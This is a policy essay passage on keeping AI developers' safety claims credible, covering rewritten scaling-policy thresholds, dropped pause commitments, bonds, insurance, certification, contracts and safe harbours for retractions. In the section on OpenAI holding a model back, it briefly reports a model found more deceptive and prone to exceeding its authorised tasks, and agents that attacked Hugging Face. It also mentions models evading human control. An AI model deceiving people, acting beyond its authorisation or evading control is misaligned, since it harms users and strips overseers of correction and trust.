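The timing of the rewrite looks bad but doesn't prove much. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Under version 2.2, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to meet a security standard and write an argument about risk, but not to pause, so the company wasn't avoiding an imminent pause. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the harder thresholds. As a result, nobody will find out whether it would have kept its old promises at those thresholds.

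Smaller edits to a threshold can also matter. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its new threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, refers to progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity. A threshold based on productivity would probably have been met sooner, since doubling what researchers produce needn't double progress. By August, Anthropic was listing updated thresholds for both automated research and new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous risk report. It publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but few readers will use them to check whether "below the threshold" refers to the same threshold in two reports.

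Other developers have also changed their conditions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called this "moving goalpost" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to Axios, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at set danger thresholds. The seven reviewers include prominent researchers who were already worried about advanced AI, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action, so their grades reflect a demanding standard. The finding about pause commitments depends less on their opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. Anthropic still came first in the index, with a C+, five months after its rewrite, so a company can apparently rewrite a condition and keep its lead when its rivals are doing the same.

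A larger penalty does more to deter a careless company, as in the warranty argument, only while loosening the condition would cost the company more than the penalty. If loosening it costs $5 million in bad publicity, the company will do that whether the penalty is $20 million or $200 million. Anthropic's old conditions threatened its ability to train new models, which is about as large a loss as an AI company can face. Removing a sentence from a website is a much smaller loss, so a company has less reason to rewrite the rule that requires it. A revocation rule for claims might therefore last longer than a promise to pause, although no frontier developer has tried one.

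### When OpenAI held a model back

Companies sometimes act on bad test results even when that means giving up a planned release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

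This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a product launch, even when competitors are close behind. It is weaker evidence about conditions that outsiders can enforce, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided the model had failed. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

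Anthropic has also held back since giving up its old promises. Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy that month. So developers who drop a firm condition can still be careful, but outsiders can no longer say in advance when the company has to act, or show afterwards that it failed to.

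### Bonds and insurance

A bond is one way to stop a company from escaping its own condition. The company deposits money with a third party at the start and forfeits it if the claim is revoked. It should also forfeit the bond if it loosens the condition while the claim stands.

In the pharmacy example, a $6 million bond would deter the careless chain in all three cases where it would otherwise make the claim. With one lenient audit a year, the bond turns the chain's expected gain of $1.2 million into an expected loss of about $1.4 million. Where the chain has a three-in-four chance of loosening the condition, the bond turns an expected gain of $5 million into an expected loss of $1 million. The careful chain would still gain at least $7.9 million in each case, before the cost of tying up the money.

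Forfeited money should go to the customers who relied on the claim, as a warranty payment would, and not to the auditor, who would then profit from finding failures. The bond has to be larger than what the company gains from the claim, but it doesn't have to cover all the harm a failed product might do, which would be impossible for a catastrophe. Even so, a reassuring claim might be worth billions to a frontier developer about to sell shares to the public, and a small competitor with equally safe software may not be able to raise a bond at all.

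Insurance could help or do the opposite. Suppose an insurer covers the chains' $20 million losses and can't tell the careful from the careless. If one chain in five is careless, the average expected loss is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = $6.4 million

An insurer charging that premium would break even, and every chain, careful or careless, would gain $3.6 million by making the claim, so the claim would no longer distinguish careful chains from careless ones. It would do so only if the insurer tested each chatbot and charged the careless chain close to $20 million, or left each chain to bear much of its own loss.

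Some insurers test AI tools before covering them. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at Armilla's initial assessment. Like a revocable claim, such cover needs a measured starting point and an agreed drop that counts as failure. Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers price risks from past losses, so they are more likely to help with chatbot errors than with a model that evades human control.

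### Certificates and purchase contracts

Certification takes the choice of condition away from the company. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents introduced in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines a certificate with access to insurance. As introduced, the certificate expires after a year, and the holder has to repeat the technical tests every quarter to keep it. A buyer still needs to know which risks the tests cover and what error rate they allow before treating the certificate as proof that a particular product is safe.

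The largest developers may be moving towards something similar. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by them and answers to the SEC. A shared body would make it harder for one developer to rewrite its own condition. The developers could still weaken the conditions together, which is a reason to have a government agency oversee the body, as the SEC does for stockbrokers' regulator. If the body tests models only before release, it won't detect claims that become false afterwards.

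A purchase contract is often the simplest protection, because a vendor can't normally change a signed contract without the buyer's agreement. The hospital that buys the discharge-summary tool could write the 2% claim and its monthly audit into the contract, with a right to cancel if the claim is revoked. But after the FTC's settlement with Evolv, only 5 of 65 eligible customers canceled, so a vendor may not fear that right very much. An automatic price cut would work better, since the hospital wouldn't have to replace the software to benefit. Cloud-computing companies already credit customers with part of the bill when uptime falls below a promised percentage, though customers often have to apply for the credit.

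Contracts protect buyers with bargaining power. A hospital chain or a government department can insist on such terms, and a small clinic could copy the terms if the larger buyer published its contract. A parent who signs a teenager up for a chatbot has to accept whatever terms the company offers.

### Protecting companies that retract quickly

Retracting a claim may give a company's opponents evidence against it. Customers can quote the retraction in court as an admission that the claim was false, and investors can ask how long the company had known. American courts don't let plaintiffs prove fault by citing some safety measures taken after the harm, but a company can't be sure a judge would treat a retraction as one of them, so its lawyers may well advise it to say nothing.

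Under a safe harbour, a company that retracts a claim promptly wouldn't be fined for having made it. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith already gives some protection, but companies don't have to correct anything to qualify. A safe harbour for retractions could require that the company had adequate evidence when it made the claim, published the condition in advance, withdrew the claim by the deadline and told the people who had relied on it. It shouldn't cover deliberate lies or stop customers from suing over injuries.

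Two older schemes suggest that this could work. In 1995 Congress protected listed companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts, if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 high-technology companies and found that they published more forecasts afterwards. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had been keeping companies quiet, though the additional forecasts weren't necessarily better. American pilots have a scheme that is closer to retracting a claim. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

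The last limit matters for AI companies too. Without it, a careless company could make a claim, collect the extra sales until an auditor caught it, retract promptly and start again with a new claim. A safe harbour reduces the loss from revocation for every company, and the third case in the table shows what happens when that loss is too small. Limiting each company to one protected retraction every few years for the same kind of claim would help honest companies that were unlucky, without reducing the loss from repeated retractions.

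### Requiring a minimum claim

A safe harbour doesn't help if a company never makes a claim. A law could require every company above a certain size to answer a few important questions. A seller of medical chatbots might have to state its rate of harmful errors, how it measured the rate and what result would make it withdraw the figure. It could instead answer "we have not measured this", which takes no effort to write and from which a hospital would learn a good deal. The salad-dressing study suggests that some buyers who overlook a missing label would react to a printed one.

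Companies will concentrate on whatever a short list of compulsory questions covers, and small developers will find the audits harder to afford than large ones will. The regulator also has to define "harmful error" well enough that two companies' figures mean the same thing. That is feasible for answers about medicines, because pharmacists largely agree on which ones are dangerous. Nobody has a comparable definition for whether a frontier model might evade human control. On that question, a law could usefully require no more today than a list of the tests the developer ran, the results, and the outsiders who had enough access to repeat the tests.
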